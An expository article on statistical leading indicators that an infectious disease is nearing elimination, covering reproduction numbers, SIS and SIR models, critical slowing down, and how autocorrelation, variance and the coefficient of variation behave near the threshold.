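# Leading indicators that a disease is approaching elimination

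## Elimination and the reproduction number of one

Eliminating an infectious disease means reducing new infections to zero in a defined area through deliberate effort, and keeping them there. Health agencies pursue this with vaccines, drugs, insecticides and clean water, usually over decades, and the people running a successful campaign eventually have to judge how close they are and whether they can ease off. Leading indicators are statistics intended to help with that judgement. They draw on the general theory of systems near a threshold. As transmission falls toward the level at which a disease can no longer sustain itself, the number of infected people should take longer to settle after random ups and downs, and this slowing may be detectable in surveillance data.

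### Control, elimination and eradication

The World Health Organization (WHO) uses definitions from the 1997 Dahlem Workshop. Control means reducing a disease to a locally acceptable level. Elimination of infection means reducing new infections with a particular pathogen to zero in a defined area. Both require continued measures, because the disease could otherwise resurge or return from elsewhere. Eradication means reducing new infections to zero permanently and worldwide, and the measures can stop only then. Campaigns have so far eradicated one human disease, smallpox, and one animal disease, rinderpest (cattle plague).

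Official targets use the word "elimination" more loosely than this. Khawar, Donovan and colleagues (2023), in *Elimination and eradication goals for communicable diseases*, reviewed the goals that WHO and its partners had set for 27 infectious conditions. They found nine kinds of goal, six of which amounted to differing degrees of control. The most common source of confusion is "elimination as a public health problem", a goal that can be met while cases still occur. For leprosy, Klepac, Metcalf and colleagues (2013) note in *Towards the endgame and beyond*, it means fewer than one case in 10,000 people. *Quantitative analyses and modelling to support achievement of the 2020 goals*, a modelling study of nine neglected tropical diseases, warns that this loose usage is potentially dangerous, because the disease may rebound if a programme relaxes after reaching such a target.

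Prevalence is the number or share of people infected at a given moment, and incidence is the number of new infections or cases in a period. Most of the theory concerns prevalence, but most surveillance systems collect incidence because the dates when each person was infected and recovered are generally unknown, as Southall, Tildesley and Dyson (2020) point out in *Prospects for detecting early warning signals in discrete event sequence data*.

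### The reproduction number and the vaccination threshold

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of new infections that one infected person causes in a fully susceptible population without control. Sharma, Sharma and Singh (2023), in *Etymologia*, trace its modern use to George Macdonald's malaria models of 1952. The effective reproduction number, R, is the same average under the immunity and control actually in place. If a share p of the population is immune, that share of the contacts which would have led to infection no longer does, so

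R = R0(1 − p).

When R is above one, a few infections grow into many. When it is below one, each generation of infections is on average smaller than the last and transmission cannot sustain itself. The point R = 1 is the elimination threshold. Setting R to one and solving for p gives the share of people who must be immune:

p* = 1 − 1/R0.

A campaign doesn't have to reach everybody. With an R0 of 10, one case in an unprotected population would infect ten others. If nine of those ten are immune, only one is infected, so p*, the immune share at which the reproduction number falls to one, is 90%. *The statistics of epidemic transitions* (Drake, Brett and colleagues, 2019) uses an R0 of 17 as an example, which gives a p* of about 94%.

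In practice, a programme cannot rely on simply looking up R0 and measuring coverage, because neither figure is solid enough for the comparison. Vaccines fail in some recipients, so coverage has to exceed p*. *Are the Objectives Proposed by the WHO for Routine Measles Vaccination Coverage* calculates that for an R0 of 6 the immune share must pass 83.3%, which takes 87.7% coverage if the vaccine works in 95% of people. By the same arithmetic, such a vaccine falls short even at full coverage once R0 exceeds 20.

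R0 is the bigger problem. Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*, stress that it depends on behaviour and environment as well as the pathogen, so it is not a biological constant. For measles the textbook range is 12 to 18, which would put p* between 92% and 94%. *Estimating the basic reproduction number of measles in low-and middle-income settings*, published in July 2026, fitted a transmission model to 172 antibody surveys from 57 countries and got estimates from 0.93 to 147, with fewer than 13% inside the textbook range. Some of that spread must be error (an R0 of 0.93 would mean that measles could not persist there even without vaccination), but it leaves a health ministry with no dependable target. A signal in the surveillance data that showed the threshold approaching would be appealing because no one would need to know R0 first.

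### A minimal model

Much of the theory uses the SIS model, named for the path susceptible, infected, susceptible: people who recover can catch the infection again straight away. It has two parameters. The transmission rate β is the rate at which an infected person would infect others if everyone else were susceptible, and the removal rate γ is the rate at which infected people recover, so that an infection lasts 1/γ on average. One infection among susceptible people then causes β/γ others, and in this model R = β/γ. If φ is the infected share of the population, new infections arise at rate βφ(1 − φ), because only the uninfected share 1 − φ can catch anything, and recoveries occur at rate γφ. The infected share therefore changes at the rate

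dφ/dt = βφ(1 − φ) − γφ.

The infected fraction of the population, φ, stops changing when new infections balance recoveries, which happens at φ = 1 − γ/β = 1 − 1/R. This is the endemic equilibrium, the level around which a persisting disease fluctuates. It is 80% at R = 5, 50% at R = 2, about 23% at R = 1.3 and a little under 5% at R = 1.05. It falls smoothly to zero as R falls to 1, so there is no sudden drop in the average level of infection to notice.

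In the SIR model (susceptible, infected, removed), people who recover have lasting immunity, so a disease stays endemic only if births or other arrivals supply new susceptible people. Infection and immunity then change together, and prevalence can overshoot its equilibrium and swing back in repeated epidemics.

### Why falling cases do not settle the matter

Infections fall whenever the average infected person is currently infecting fewer than one other, which can happen even when R is above one. R is the number of people a case would infect once infection is rare, and elimination requires it to be below one. In the SIS model, R is β/γ, and the number a case actually infects is β/γ multiplied by the susceptible share of the population. Suppose that 80% of a population is infected and control suddenly cuts β/γ from 5 to 1.3. Only a fifth of the population is susceptible, so each case infects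 about 0.26 others and prevalence falls steeply. As it falls, the susceptible share grows until each case again infects one other, and prevalence settles at 23%. The disease persists because β/γ never went below 1.3. Smith, Cohen and colleagues (2013), in *A sticky situation*, distinguish two similar numbers for malaria, which measure transmission under control with the population's current immunity and transmission under control once that immunity has gone. If the second is above one, malaria can return.

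Gama Dessavre, Southall and colleagues (2019) simulated this ambiguity in *The problem of detrending when analysing potential indicators of disease elimination*. They started an SIS epidemic in 20,000 people at R = 5 and lowered the transmission rate steadily. In one set of runs the decline continued until the disease died out, and in another it stopped at R = 1.3. With their parameters, the two campaigns are identical for the first 370 years of model time, so an observer in year 370 could not tell them apart. The successful campaign crosses R = 1 in year 400. (The time scale is a modelling convenience.) Prevalence eventually levels off in the stalled campaign, but only some time after the transmission rate has stopped falling.

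A plateau at 23% would be easy to notice, but an infection that leaves lasting immunity can persist at a much lower level. Drake and colleagues give a formula for the endemic level in an SIR model with births, deaths and vaccination of newborns. For their example, with an R0 of 17, an infectious period of 22 days and a population of ten million, the formula gives about 11,300 people infected at any moment before vaccination. At 92.4% coverage, R is 1.3 and the endemic level is about 210, a fall of 98%. The disease is still established, even though coverage is less than two percentage points short of the threshold. The formula ignores chance, which matters with numbers this small, but a 98% reduction can lead people to declare a programme nearly finished.

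Low case numbers can also be temporary. Klepac and colleagues describe the "honeymoon period" after a mass vaccination campaign, when so little infection circulates that few people become immune by catching it. Children whom the campaign missed accumulate, R rises slowly while cases stay low, and a large outbreak can follow, as happened with measles in Mongolia in 2001 and Burkina Faso in 2009.

Estimating R directly from case data does not avoid all these problems. An estimate based on who is infecting whom today is below one whenever cases are falling, for the reason just given. *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R*, written during the COVID-19 pandemic, adds that R may be unreliable when case numbers are small or concentrated in unusual parts of a population, and both are usually true when a disease is close to elimination. *The R = 1 threshold can misclassify epidemic stability*,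 from April 2026, argues that a single R averages over groups in which transmission differs, so a value of one can hide the start of a resurgence in some of them.

### The decision at stake

The right policy depends on whether R is above or below one, as Drake and Hay (2017) explain in *Monitoring the Path to the Elimination of Infectious Diseases*. If R is already below one, the programme only has to maintain its current effort while the remaining chains of transmission die out. If R is still slightly above one, the same effort will hold the disease at a low level indefinitely, and the programme needs an extra push, such as a supplementary vaccination campaign. A programme at R = 0.8 also has some slack, because transmission can rise by up to a quarter before R reaches one. A programme stalled at R = 1.3 has no slack, and any easing of control raises the level at which the disease settles.

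Stopping control altogether, unlike easing it, sends R back toward its local value before control began. If any infection remains, the disease then regrows, even where the campaign had brought R below one.

The standard example is the Global Malaria Eradication Programme, which the World Health Assembly launched in 1955. It relied mainly on spraying the inside walls of houses with DDT, an insecticide that keeps killing mosquitoes for months. *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) describes how WHO's expert committee planned a time-limited campaign, with an "attack" phase of total spraying followed by a "consolidation" phase in which spraying stopped and surveillance was used to find and eliminate the remaining cases. Campaign managers wanted a precise rule for when to move to consolidation, so the committee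 specified fewer than 0.5 cases per 1,000 people a year (later 0.1), blood tests on more than 10% of the population at risk, and fewer than 5% of those tests positive. The committee also insisted on local judgement, but managers quickly adopted the figures as thresholds. These figures measured how much malaria there was, or how thoroughly people had looked for it, but not what R would be once spraying ended.

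Sri Lanka easily met any such standard. *Malaria resurgence* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2012) reports that spraying cut the island's malaria from 2.8 million cases in 1946 to 17 in 1963, of which 11 came from abroad. Spraying stopped in 1964, and by 1969 there were 538,000 cases. Spraying had presumably kept R well below one, but the mosquitoes could still transmit malaria, and R rose above one again without it. Weakened surveillance and the movement of people for mining and farming made the resurgence worse, and Nájera and colleagues add that the surveillance system failed to react to four years of clear deterioration. In Garki, Nigeria, a pilot project pushed malaria prevalence below 5%, but it returned to about 50% after the project ended.

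In 1969 the World Health Assembly abandoned the short, uniform campaign against malaria. It kept eradication as the ultimate objective but endorsed a return to control wherever eradication did not yet seem feasible. Lack of money was a major reason. The United States, which had supplied more than 85% of WHO's special malaria account, had stopped contributing in 1963.

Cohen and colleagues collected 75 malaria resurgences in 61 countries between the 1930s and the 2000s, and found that 68 had been attributed at least partly to weakened control in published accounts. Only 16% of the suggested causes came with any detailed analysis, though weakened control also accounts for most of the better-documented claims. Smith and colleagues found resurgence in 36 of 49 countries that had tried and failed to eliminate malaria, but in only 4 of 50 that had succeeded, even though travellers kept bringing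 the parasite back. The countries that succeeded were richer and had less malaria to begin with, which explains part of the gap but, by the same analysis, not all of it. Getting from very few infections to none seems to matter a good deal more than the small difference in case counts would suggest.

### Three questions

A programme manager looking at a long decline therefore has three things to find out. The first is whether R is still above one but close to it, which bears on whether to add effort. Slower recovery from disturbances is mainly a signal of this closeness. The second is whether R is below one under present control. If it is, the programme should maintain that control through what may be a long tail of infections. The third is whether the last infection is gone, which depends on the number of infected people, including those whom surveillance has missed, and cannot be determined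 from R alone.

The answers to the last two questions can differ. R can stay below one for years while infections remain. Infection can also disappear by chance from a place where R is still above one, a state Drake and Hay call fragile because the next imported case can start the disease up again. Even a confident yes to all three questions would not have shown that Sri Lanka could stop spraying, since infected travellers were still arriving and what mattered from 1964 on was the value of R without spraying.

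## Why fluctuations change as transmission falls toward the threshold

Prevalence in a real population fluctuates around its endemic equilibrium because, by chance, slightly more people catch the infection than recover from it in some weeks, and slightly fewer in others. Prevalence returns toward equilibrium quickly when R is high and slowly when R is close to one. The slow return near a threshold is called critical slowing down. In *Estimating the distance to an epidemic threshold*, O'Dea, Park and Drake (2018) credit Wissel (1984) with the idea that it could reveal an approaching threshold. In the SIS model, a few lines of algebra give the strength of this slowing and its effect on fluctuations in the number of people infected.

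### The return to equilibrium

In a population of 10,000, suppose an infection lasts five days on average (γ = 0.2 a day). At R = 5, the equilibrium is 8,000 infected people, and each day 1,600 recover and 1,600 catch the infection. If 100 more people become infected, recoveries rise to 1,620 a day, while new infections fall to about 1,540 because only 1,900 susceptible people remain instead of 2,000. Prevalence drops by roughly 80 a day at first, and most of the excess is gone within two days.

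At R = 1.1 the equilibrium is 909 infected people, with about 182 recoveries and 182 new infections a day. The same 100 extra infections raise recoveries to 202 a day and new infections to almost 200, since more people are passing the infection on and the number of susceptible people has barely fallen, from 9,091 to 8,991. Prevalence now drops by only about two a day. It returns toward equilibrium because infected people have fewer susceptible people to infect, and that shortage is slight when infection is rare.

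For the general case, write the infected share as φ = φ* + x, where φ* = 1 − 1/R is the equilibrium and x is the disturbance. Putting this into the SIS equation gives

dx/dt = −(β − γ)x − βx².

When x is small, x² is far smaller and the last term hardly matters. What remains is exponential decay at the rate β − γ, which equals γ(R − 1) because β = γR. The return time T, in which a disturbance shrinks to about 37% of its size, is therefore

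T = 1/(γ(R − 1)).

For the five-day infection, T is 1.25 days at R = 5, 5 days at R = 2, about 17 days at R = 1.3 and 100 days at R = 1.05. Hardly any infection lasts 100 days, but the disturbance can, because each extra case produces almost one more before that infection ends.

The return time also depends on how long an infection lasts. It is the average infectious period, 1/γ, divided by R − 1. O'Regan and Drake (2013), in *Theory of early warning signals of disease emergence and leading indicators*, the paper that worked out most of this theory for elimination, used an SIS example in which people stay infected for ten years. At R = 1.05 the return time would then be 200 years, and no health programme could watch a disturbance of that kind die away. (One sentence in their paper has the return time decreasing as β approaches γ, but their own formula gives an increase.)

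At exactly R = 1, the formula for T gives infinity. The remaining x² term still makes infection decline, but each halving takes twice as long as the one before. If 1% of people have the five-day infection, prevalence takes 500 days to halve and another 1,000 days to halve again. Looker, Rock and Dyson (2026) warn in *Critical-like growth in non-critical transitions* that calculations without the x² term therefore become inaccurate very close to the threshold. The theory is much more accurate while R is approaching 1 than when it crosses 1.

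### The transcritical bifurcation

A bifurcation is a point at which a small change in a system's parameters qualitatively changes its long-run behaviour. The SIS model has an infection-free equilibrium and an endemic one. When R is above one, the infection-free equilibrium is unstable because a few infections grow at the rate β − γ, while the endemic equilibrium is stable because small disturbances around it shrink at the same rate. As R falls, the endemic equilibrium falls toward zero. The two equilibria meet at R = 1 and exchange stability, which is called a transcritical bifurcation. Below that point, the infection-free equilibrium is stable, and the endemic one would require a negative number of infected people. Disturbances shrink more slowly near the threshold because the rate β − γ changes sign continuously and so must pass through zero.

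Much of the interest in critical slowing down comes from ecology and climate science, where researchers fear sudden collapse. A lake, for example, can turn from clear to murky within a season and stay murky even after the pollution stops. In the SIS model, by contrast, the equilibrium prevalence falls smoothly to zero as R falls to one, and it rises along the same path if R goes above one again. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, class the transcritical bifurcation as non-catastrophic but preceded by slowing down, and *Anticipating regime shifts by mixing early warning signals from different nodes* makes the same point about SIS models. A signal before such a smooth change is close to a false alarm for someone worried about collapse, but it is the signal a disease programme is looking for.

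Slowing before this kind of extinction has experimental support, though from water fleas rather than a disease. Boettiger and colleagues describe an experiment in which Drake and Griffen reduced the food supply of *Daphnia* populations until their growth rate fell below zero. Variation and autocorrelation both increased before the populations collapsed.

Slowing can also occur without any threshold. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model in which prey decline smoothly as predators take more of them. Variance and autocorrelation rise and later fall, although the system never crosses a bifurcation. Looker and colleagues examine another way similar signals can arise. In models with two or more interacting quantities, such as the susceptible and infected numbers in an SIR model, a disturbance can grow before it decays, and the variance can rise even though the stability of the equilibrium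 hasn't changed. This can't happen around a fixed equilibrium in a model with a single quantity, such as the SIS model. A lengthening return time is therefore evidence that the pull toward equilibrium has weakened, but it suggests that R is close to one only if there is some independent reason to think that falling transmission is the cause.

Strictly speaking, a place that receives infected travellers has no bifurcation. O'Regan and Drake include infection from outside at a constant rate η per susceptible person, which removes the infection-free equilibrium because the disease keeps being reintroduced. The return time still lengthens near R = 1, but the signal is weaker than in a closed population because the return time has a maximum. From their equations, this maximum is 1/(2√(γη)), or about 11 infectious periods at the importation rate they chose.

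### Autocorrelation

Random variation constantly disturbs the number of infections, and autocorrelation measures how long these disturbances last without identifying each one. This is useful in surveillance, where nobody can add 100 infections and time the return to the usual level.

Suppose that prevalence today is above its equilibrium by some amount. After t days, a fraction exp(−t/T) of that excess remains on average. New chance events will have pushed prevalence up or down in the meantime, but they are as likely to go one way as the other, whatever today's excess was. The best prediction of the deviation in t days' time is therefore today's deviation multiplied by exp(−t/T). If the typical size of the fluctuations isn't changing, this multiplier is also the correlation between observations t days apart:

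autocorrelation at lag t = exp(−t/T).

The same epidemic can show a strong or weak trend in lag-1 autocorrelation (the correlation between each observation and the one before it), depending on the interval between observations. With weekly observations of the five-day infection, the autocorrelation is almost zero at R = 5, 0.66 at R = 1.3 and 0.93 at R = 1.05. With daily observations, it is already 0.94 at R = 1.3 and rises only to 0.99 at R = 1.05. With observations every 30 days, it barely changes between R = 5 and R = 2, but is 0.17 at R = 1.3 and 0.74 at R = 1.05.

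R can be calculated from the autocorrelation and the infectious period, without estimating R0, vaccine coverage or the transmission rate. The return time is −t divided by the natural logarithm of the autocorrelation at lag t, and R − 1 is the infectious period divided by the return time. A weekly autocorrelation of 0.66 thus implies a return time of about 17 days and, for an infection with a five-day infectious period at its endemic equilibrium, an R of about 1.3. O'Dea and colleagues build on the same relationship when they define the distance to the threshold as the rate at which deviations shrink.

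The signal becomes harder to measure as it strengthens. Two observations much closer together than the return time are nearly identical, so a long series can hold little independent information. Ten years of surveillance cover nearly 3,000 return times at R = 5 but only about 36 at R = 1.05. Any estimate of the autocorrelation at R = 1.05 is therefore rough, even if every infection is counted.

### Variance and the coefficient of variation

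In the SIS model, the variance of prevalence grows as transmission falls toward the threshold, but only to a modest limit, even though disturbances last longer.

Each new infection adds one to the number of infected people and each recovery subtracts one. If nothing pulled the number back, every such event would add one to the variance. At equilibrium, with I* people infected, infections and recoveries each occur at the rate γI*, so together they add variance at the rate 2γI*. Deviations shrink at the rate γ(R − 1), and squared deviations shrink twice as fast, so the pull toward equilibrium removes a variance V at the rate 2γ(R − 1)V. The two rates balance when

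V = I*/(R − 1).

The equilibrium number is I* = N(R − 1)/R in a population of N people. The factor R − 1 cancels, leaving

V = N/R.

The noise comes from infections and recoveries, which become rarer as the disease does, and the pull toward equilibrium weakens in the same proportion. Both the noise and the pull reach zero at R = 1, so the variance stays finite. Gama Dessavre and colleagues give the variance of the infected share of the population as 1/(NR).

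Dividing the standard deviation √(N/R) by the mean gives the coefficient of variation (CV):

CV = √R/(√N(R − 1)).

This does grow without limit as R approaches one, because the mean goes to zero and the standard deviation doesn't. For the five-day infection in 10,000 people, the formulas give:

| R | Return time (days) | Autocorrelation, one week apart | Mean number infected | Standard deviation | CV |
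|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.004 | 8,000 | 45 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.25 | 5,000 | 71 | 1.4% |
| 1.3 | 17 | 0.66 | 2,308 | 88 | 3.8% |
| 1.1 | 50 | 0.87 | 909 | 95 | 10.5% |
| 1.05 | 100 | 0.93 | 476 | 98 | 20.5% |

Between R = 1.3 and the threshold, the variance increases by only 30%, from 7,692 to 10,000. Even in theory, then, it is a poor guide to how close R is to one during the last part of a campaign, when this matters most. The CV, by contrast, nearly triples between R = 1.3 and R = 1.1. These results are for prevalence, and Southall and colleagues found that counts of new cases need not follow the same trends.

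The formulas treat the number infected as a continuous quantity with a bell-shaped distribution. Both approximations weaken near the threshold, because they are reasonable only while the mean is several standard deviations above zero. At R = 1.01 in a population of 10,000, the mean and the standard deviation would both be about 99, and a bell curve would put one-sixth of its probability on negative numbers of patients. O'Regan and Drake note that this approximation cannot describe chance extinction, which becomes a real possibility at such numbers. As a rule of thumb, R − 1 should be several times larger than 1/√N, where N is the population size. Since 1/√N is 0.01 for a town of 10,000 but only 0.0003 for a country of ten million, the theory remains usable much closer to the threshold in a large population.

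The formulas also assume that prevalence has had time to settle at each value of R, which works best when the infection is short and the campaign is slow. In the campaign that Gama Dessavre and colleagues simulated, an infection lasts five years and R falls by 0.01 a year. When R reaches about 1.22, the return time and the time left until R reaches 1 are both roughly 22 years. After that, prevalence can't settle before R reaches the threshold. As the threshold approached, the equilibrium formula for the variance drifted away from their simulations, while a calculation that followed the changing transmission rate stayed accurate. In that calculation, the CV rises steeply just after R falls below 1. For the five-day infection, with R falling by 0.1 a year, prevalence runs out of time to settle only when R reaches about 1.04.

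### The source of the noise

The ceiling on the variance depends on where the noise comes from. The SIS calculation above assumes it comes only from individual infections and recoveries happening at random times. More generally, the variance is the strength of the noise divided by twice the rate of return to equilibrium, as *Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions* sets out for several kinds of noise.

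Many textbook accounts instead assume noise of fixed strength. *Heterogeneous Population Dynamics and Scaling Laws near Epidemic Outbreaks* (2014) adds this kind of noise to an SIS model, so outside disturbances stay equally strong however few people are infected. The variance is then inversely proportional to the rate of return and grows without limit as β approaches γ. Fixed noise applied to the endemic side would multiply the variance by 40 as R falls from 5 to 1.1, whereas random infections and recoveries alone multiply it by about 4.5.

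A third possibility is noise proportional to the number infected. When the disease is rare, weather that makes everyone slightly more infectious has roughly this effect, because it causes ten times as many extra cases if ten times as many people are infected. The general formula then gives a variance proportional to (R − 1)/R², which rises until R has fallen to 2 and then declines to zero at R = 1. An analyst waiting for variance to rise would therefore see it fall as R drops from 2 to 1. Gama Dessavre and colleagues mention a similar result from O'Regan and Burton, who found that variance increased when the noise was added from outside but could decrease when it was intrinsic to transmission.

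Autocorrelation is exp(−t/T) in all three cases, because the strength of the noise cancels when the covariance is divided by the variance. This is a strong reason to prefer autocorrelation as an indicator, since a health ministry would rarely know which kind of noise dominates its data. However, this assumes that each disturbance is independent of the last. If a wet season raises transmission for three months, prevalence will stay high throughout, whatever the return time is, and autocorrelation will rise even if recovery from disturbances has not slowed.

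### Approaching from below

Disease emergence, which researchers often treat as elimination in reverse, starts with R below one. A gradual change, such as declining vaccination or a mutation in the pathogen, then pushes R up toward the threshold. Slowing down looks the same whether R approaches the threshold from above or below, but the variance and the CV behave quite differently in the two cases.

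Below the threshold, a disease can persist only through importation. The standard model is the birth–death–immigration process, in which infected people arrive at a steady rate ζ, each infects others at rate β, and each recovers at rate γ. The model ignores any shortage of susceptible people, which is reasonable when few are infected. Brett, Drake and Rohani (2017) used it in *Anticipating the emergence of infectious diseases* because it has an exact solution that remains valid when only a handful of people are infected. The mean number infected settles at ζ/(γ(1 − R)), where R = β/γ, because at that level arrivals make up for the amount by which recoveries exceed local infections.

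Below the threshold, the variance again follows from the balance between noise and the return to the mean. Infections, arrivals and recoveries together add variance at 2γ times the mean, and the pull toward the mean removes it at the rate 2γ(1 − R)V, so the variance V is the mean divided by 1 − R. This matches the expression above the threshold, where the variance was the mean divided by R − 1. The means, however, change in opposite directions as R approaches one. As R falls toward one from above, the endemic level shrinks and cancels the effect of the slower return to the mean. As R rises toward one from below, each imported case leads to more infections, so the mean grows and adds to that effect.

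| | R above one, no importation | R below one, steady importation |
|---|---|---|
| Return time | 1/(γ(R − 1)), grows without limit | 1/(γ(1 − R)), grows without limit |
| Mean number infected | N(1 − 1/R), falls to zero | ζ/(γ(1 − R)), grows without limit |
| Variance | N/R, rises to N | ζ/(γ(1 − R)²), grows without limit |
| CV | √R/(√N(R − 1)), grows without limit | √(γ/ζ), constant |
| Variance divided by mean | 1/(R − 1), grows without limit | 1/(1 − R), grows without limit |

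With one imported case a day and a five-day infection, the mean is 10 infected people at R = 0.5, 50 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.95. The standard deviation rises from 4.5 to 22 to 45, so the CV stays at 45%. Someone who expected the CV to rise sharply near the threshold, as it does in elimination, would miss an emerging disease. *Anticipating the emergence of infectious diseases* reports this problem in simulations, where the CV performed poorly while the variance and the autocorrelation responded.

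Slowing down is easier to picture through the chains of transmission that imported cases start. In the model, each chain contains 1/(1 − R) cases on average, including the imported case, which is 2 cases at R = 0.5 and 20 at R = 0.95. Even near the threshold, most chains are short, but Brett and colleagues point out that a few become very long and keep prevalence high long after the importation that began them.

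In a finite population, the supply of susceptible people eventually limits chains of transmission, so fluctuations can't grow indefinitely. When Brett and colleagues simulated the SIS model with importation, the autocorrelation and the variance divided by the mean both peaked near R = 1 in large populations. In a population of 100, the peaks were less clear and came at a higher R.

During a successful elimination campaign in a country with imported cases, the autocorrelation rises to a peak as R falls toward one. It then declines as R falls further, because chains from imported cases become shorter. For the five-day infection, the weekly autocorrelation is 0.66 at both R = 1.3 and R = 0.7. The manager can therefore use a single reading to estimate how far R is from one, but not to answer the second question, whether R is already below one.

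O'Regan and Drake found elimination much easier to anticipate than emergence in their simulations, partly because an endemic disease provides thousands of infections from which to measure fluctuations and an emerging one provides very few. Brett, O'Dea and colleagues got better results for emergence in *Anticipating epidemic transitions with imperfect data* (2018). They compared a disease whose R rose over 20 years with one that did not spread between people, a contrast they chose partly because it is easy to detect.

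### Small numbers and the CV

The CV in the elimination table increases nearly 19-fold between R = 5 and R = 1.1. This makes it look like the best indicator there, but a CV can rise simply because there is less to count. Broken legs in a city, for example, don't spread, so they have no threshold to approach. If they happen independently, the variance of the monthly count equals its mean, and the CV is one divided by the square root of the mean. The CV is therefore 10% in a city with 100 broken legs a month and 20% in a city with 25.

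The SIS formulas make it possible to separate the two effects. Since the variance is the mean divided by R − 1,

CV² = (1/mean) × 1/(R − 1).

The term 1/mean is the small-number effect, which also appears in counts of conditions that don't spread, such as broken legs. The term 1/(R − 1) is the return time in infectious periods, and it represents the slowing. Between R = 5 and R = 1.1, the fall in the number infected would by itself triple the CV, and slowing multiplies it by a further 6.3. Most of the rise in this example therefore comes from slowing. Close to the threshold, the two effects contribute about equally because the mean shrinks as fast as the return time grows.

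If R stays at 1.3 while the population shrinks from 10,000 to 1,000, perhaps because people are leaving a rural district, the mean number infected falls from 2,308 to 231 and the CV rises from 3.8% to 12%. That is higher than the CV at R = 1.1 in the original population, even though transmission per case is unchanged and the disease is no closer to elimination. The return time stays at 17 days, so a rising CV alone is not evidence of slowing down. *Which System Variables Carry Robust Early Signs of Upcoming Phase Transition?* argues that in ecological models, changes in the mean can confound changes in the size of the fluctuations, and it plots the variance instead of the CV.

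The objection also affects how much weight to give some favourable simulations. In O'Regan and Drake's tests, the CV separated populations approaching elimination from comparison populations almost perfectly. But the comparison populations had no vaccination, so their prevalence stayed high, and an indicator that responded only to falling prevalence could have done well too. A harder test would use comparison populations where a vaccination campaign stalls above R = 1, because prevalence falls there as well.

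Gama Dessavre and colleagues defend the CV by arguing that a deviation is large or small only in relation to the mean. They also find it less sensitive than the variance to errors in removing the long-term trend. Both are fair points, and in a population of constant size a large rise in the CV is still informative, but it needs to be checked against a second indicator that small numbers alone cannot change.

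One candidate is the index of dispersion, the variance divided by the mean. In the shrinking district it stays at 3.3 because the variance and the mean fall in proportion. A real decline in transmission to R = 1.1 would raise it to 10. But the index also depends on the kind of noise and on the share of infections that surveillance finds. If a clinic detects one infection in ten at random, an index of 10 in the population becomes 1.9 in the clinic's records.

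Autocorrelation avoids the objection more directly because its formula, exp(−t/T), doesn't include population size. The weekly autocorrelation in the shrinking district therefore stays at 0.66, and it would rise to 0.87 only if R fell to 1.1. If the CV rises while the autocorrelation stays flat, numbers are probably falling without any change in R. The comparison is less reliable when counts are inaccurate, because random errors that are unrelated from one week to the next lower the autocorrelation. Gama Dessavre and colleagues cite work in which such errors made it decrease where theory predicted a rise. Errors with the same variance as the true fluctuations halve the autocorrelation, so a disease at R = 1.1 would show a weekly value of about 0.43.

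## How vaccination, vector control and treatment alter the signals

The SIS formulas describe a campaign that slowly lowers the transmission rate and changes nothing else. Real campaigns vaccinate children, cure patients and kill mosquitoes, often in bursts. These measures change both the number of infections and how that number fluctuates, and some indicators that rise in the SIS model fall or weaken under other kinds of control.

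### Simulated campaigns

O'Regan and Drake tested their theory on two simulated populations. In the first, of 50,000 people, a campaign steadily lowered the transmission rate of an SIS infection with an R0 of 10 and an infectious period of ten years. In the second, of five million people, a campaign vaccinated a growing share of newborns against a measles-like SIR infection with an R0 of 17 and an infectious period of 22 days. Imported infections arrived about once a year in the first population and 100 times a year in the second. They ran each campaign 500 times, and each population another 500 times without a campaign.

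In every run they calculated the autocorrelation, variance and CV of the number infected over a moving window (a fixed-length stretch of recent data) half as long as the whole series. To measure whether a statistic was rising, they used Kendall's tau, which compares each value with every later one:

τ = (pairs where the later value is higher − pairs where it is lower) / all pairs.

In the series 3, 5, 4, 8, five of the six pairs rise and one falls, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. τ ranges from −1 for a series that always falls to 1 for one that always rises.

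A high τ is weaker evidence here than it looks, because neighbouring windows share nearly all their data. A few unusual years affect many successive values, so a population with no campaign can show a strong trend by chance, which made the comparison runs necessary. O'Regan and Drake summarised the comparison with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen campaign run has a higher τ than a randomly chosen run without a campaign. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Before calculating the AUC, they reversed the sign of τ for indicators that fell during a campaign.

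Variance, autocorrelation and the coefficient of variation all had AUCs close to 1 for elimination in the SIS model. In the SIR model, autocorrelation and the coefficient of variation did well, but variance did much worse. For emergence, the AUCs were barely above 0.5 in both models.

Some of the gap between elimination and emergence comes from how the simulations were designed. The elimination campaigns raised coverage (or its equivalent in the SIS model) by 0.2 percentage points a year, so they took 450 years to reach the threshold in the SIS model and 470 in the SIR model. The emergence runs took about 30 and 10 years. R also changed much less in the emergence runs, rising from 0.4 to 1 and from 0.68 to 1, whereas the elimination runs started at 10 and 17. But the length of the record can't explain the whole gap. O'Regan and Drake also simulated an SIR campaign that raised coverage by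 about 3.3 percentage points a year and reached the threshold in 28 years. Autocorrelation and the CV still separated these runs from those without a campaign, but variance did not because its trend differed too much from run to run.

Because the comparison runs had no campaign, a high AUC doesn't mean an indicator can locate the threshold. In the 28-year campaign, the first window covers the fall in R from 17 to 9 and the last covers the fall from 9 to 1. An indicator could score well by responding to the difference between those periods and still not distinguish an R of 1.3 from one of 0.9.

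### Immunity and the lengthening cycle

Variance rises toward the threshold in the SIS model but falls in the SIR model, because lasting immunity makes infections oscillate. An epidemic uses up susceptible people until each case infects fewer than one other, and cases decline. Births then rebuild the susceptible population until another epidemic can start. Without chance events these oscillations would fade, but random infections and recoveries keep restarting them.

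Vaccinating newborns slows the rebuilding. The five million people in the simulation have 100,000 babies a year, all susceptible at first. At 88% coverage, which brings R down to 2, fewer than 12,000 of the year's babies are susceptible, so the next epidemic takes longer to arrive. From the equations that O'Regan and Drake use, and leaving out importation, the period of the oscillation is approximately

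P = 2π/√(γμ(R − 1)),

where μ is the birth rate (here 1/50 a year) and γ is the recovery rate (365/22 a year). The period is about 2.7 years at R = 17 and 11 years at R = 2.

The swings shrink to 37% of their size in a time of 2/(μR), which is 6 years at R = 17 and 50 years at R = 2. Recovery therefore slows as R falls, but the time levels off near 100 years as R approaches the threshold of 1. It grows without limit only when R is within about 0.0003 of 1, where the oscillation disappears.

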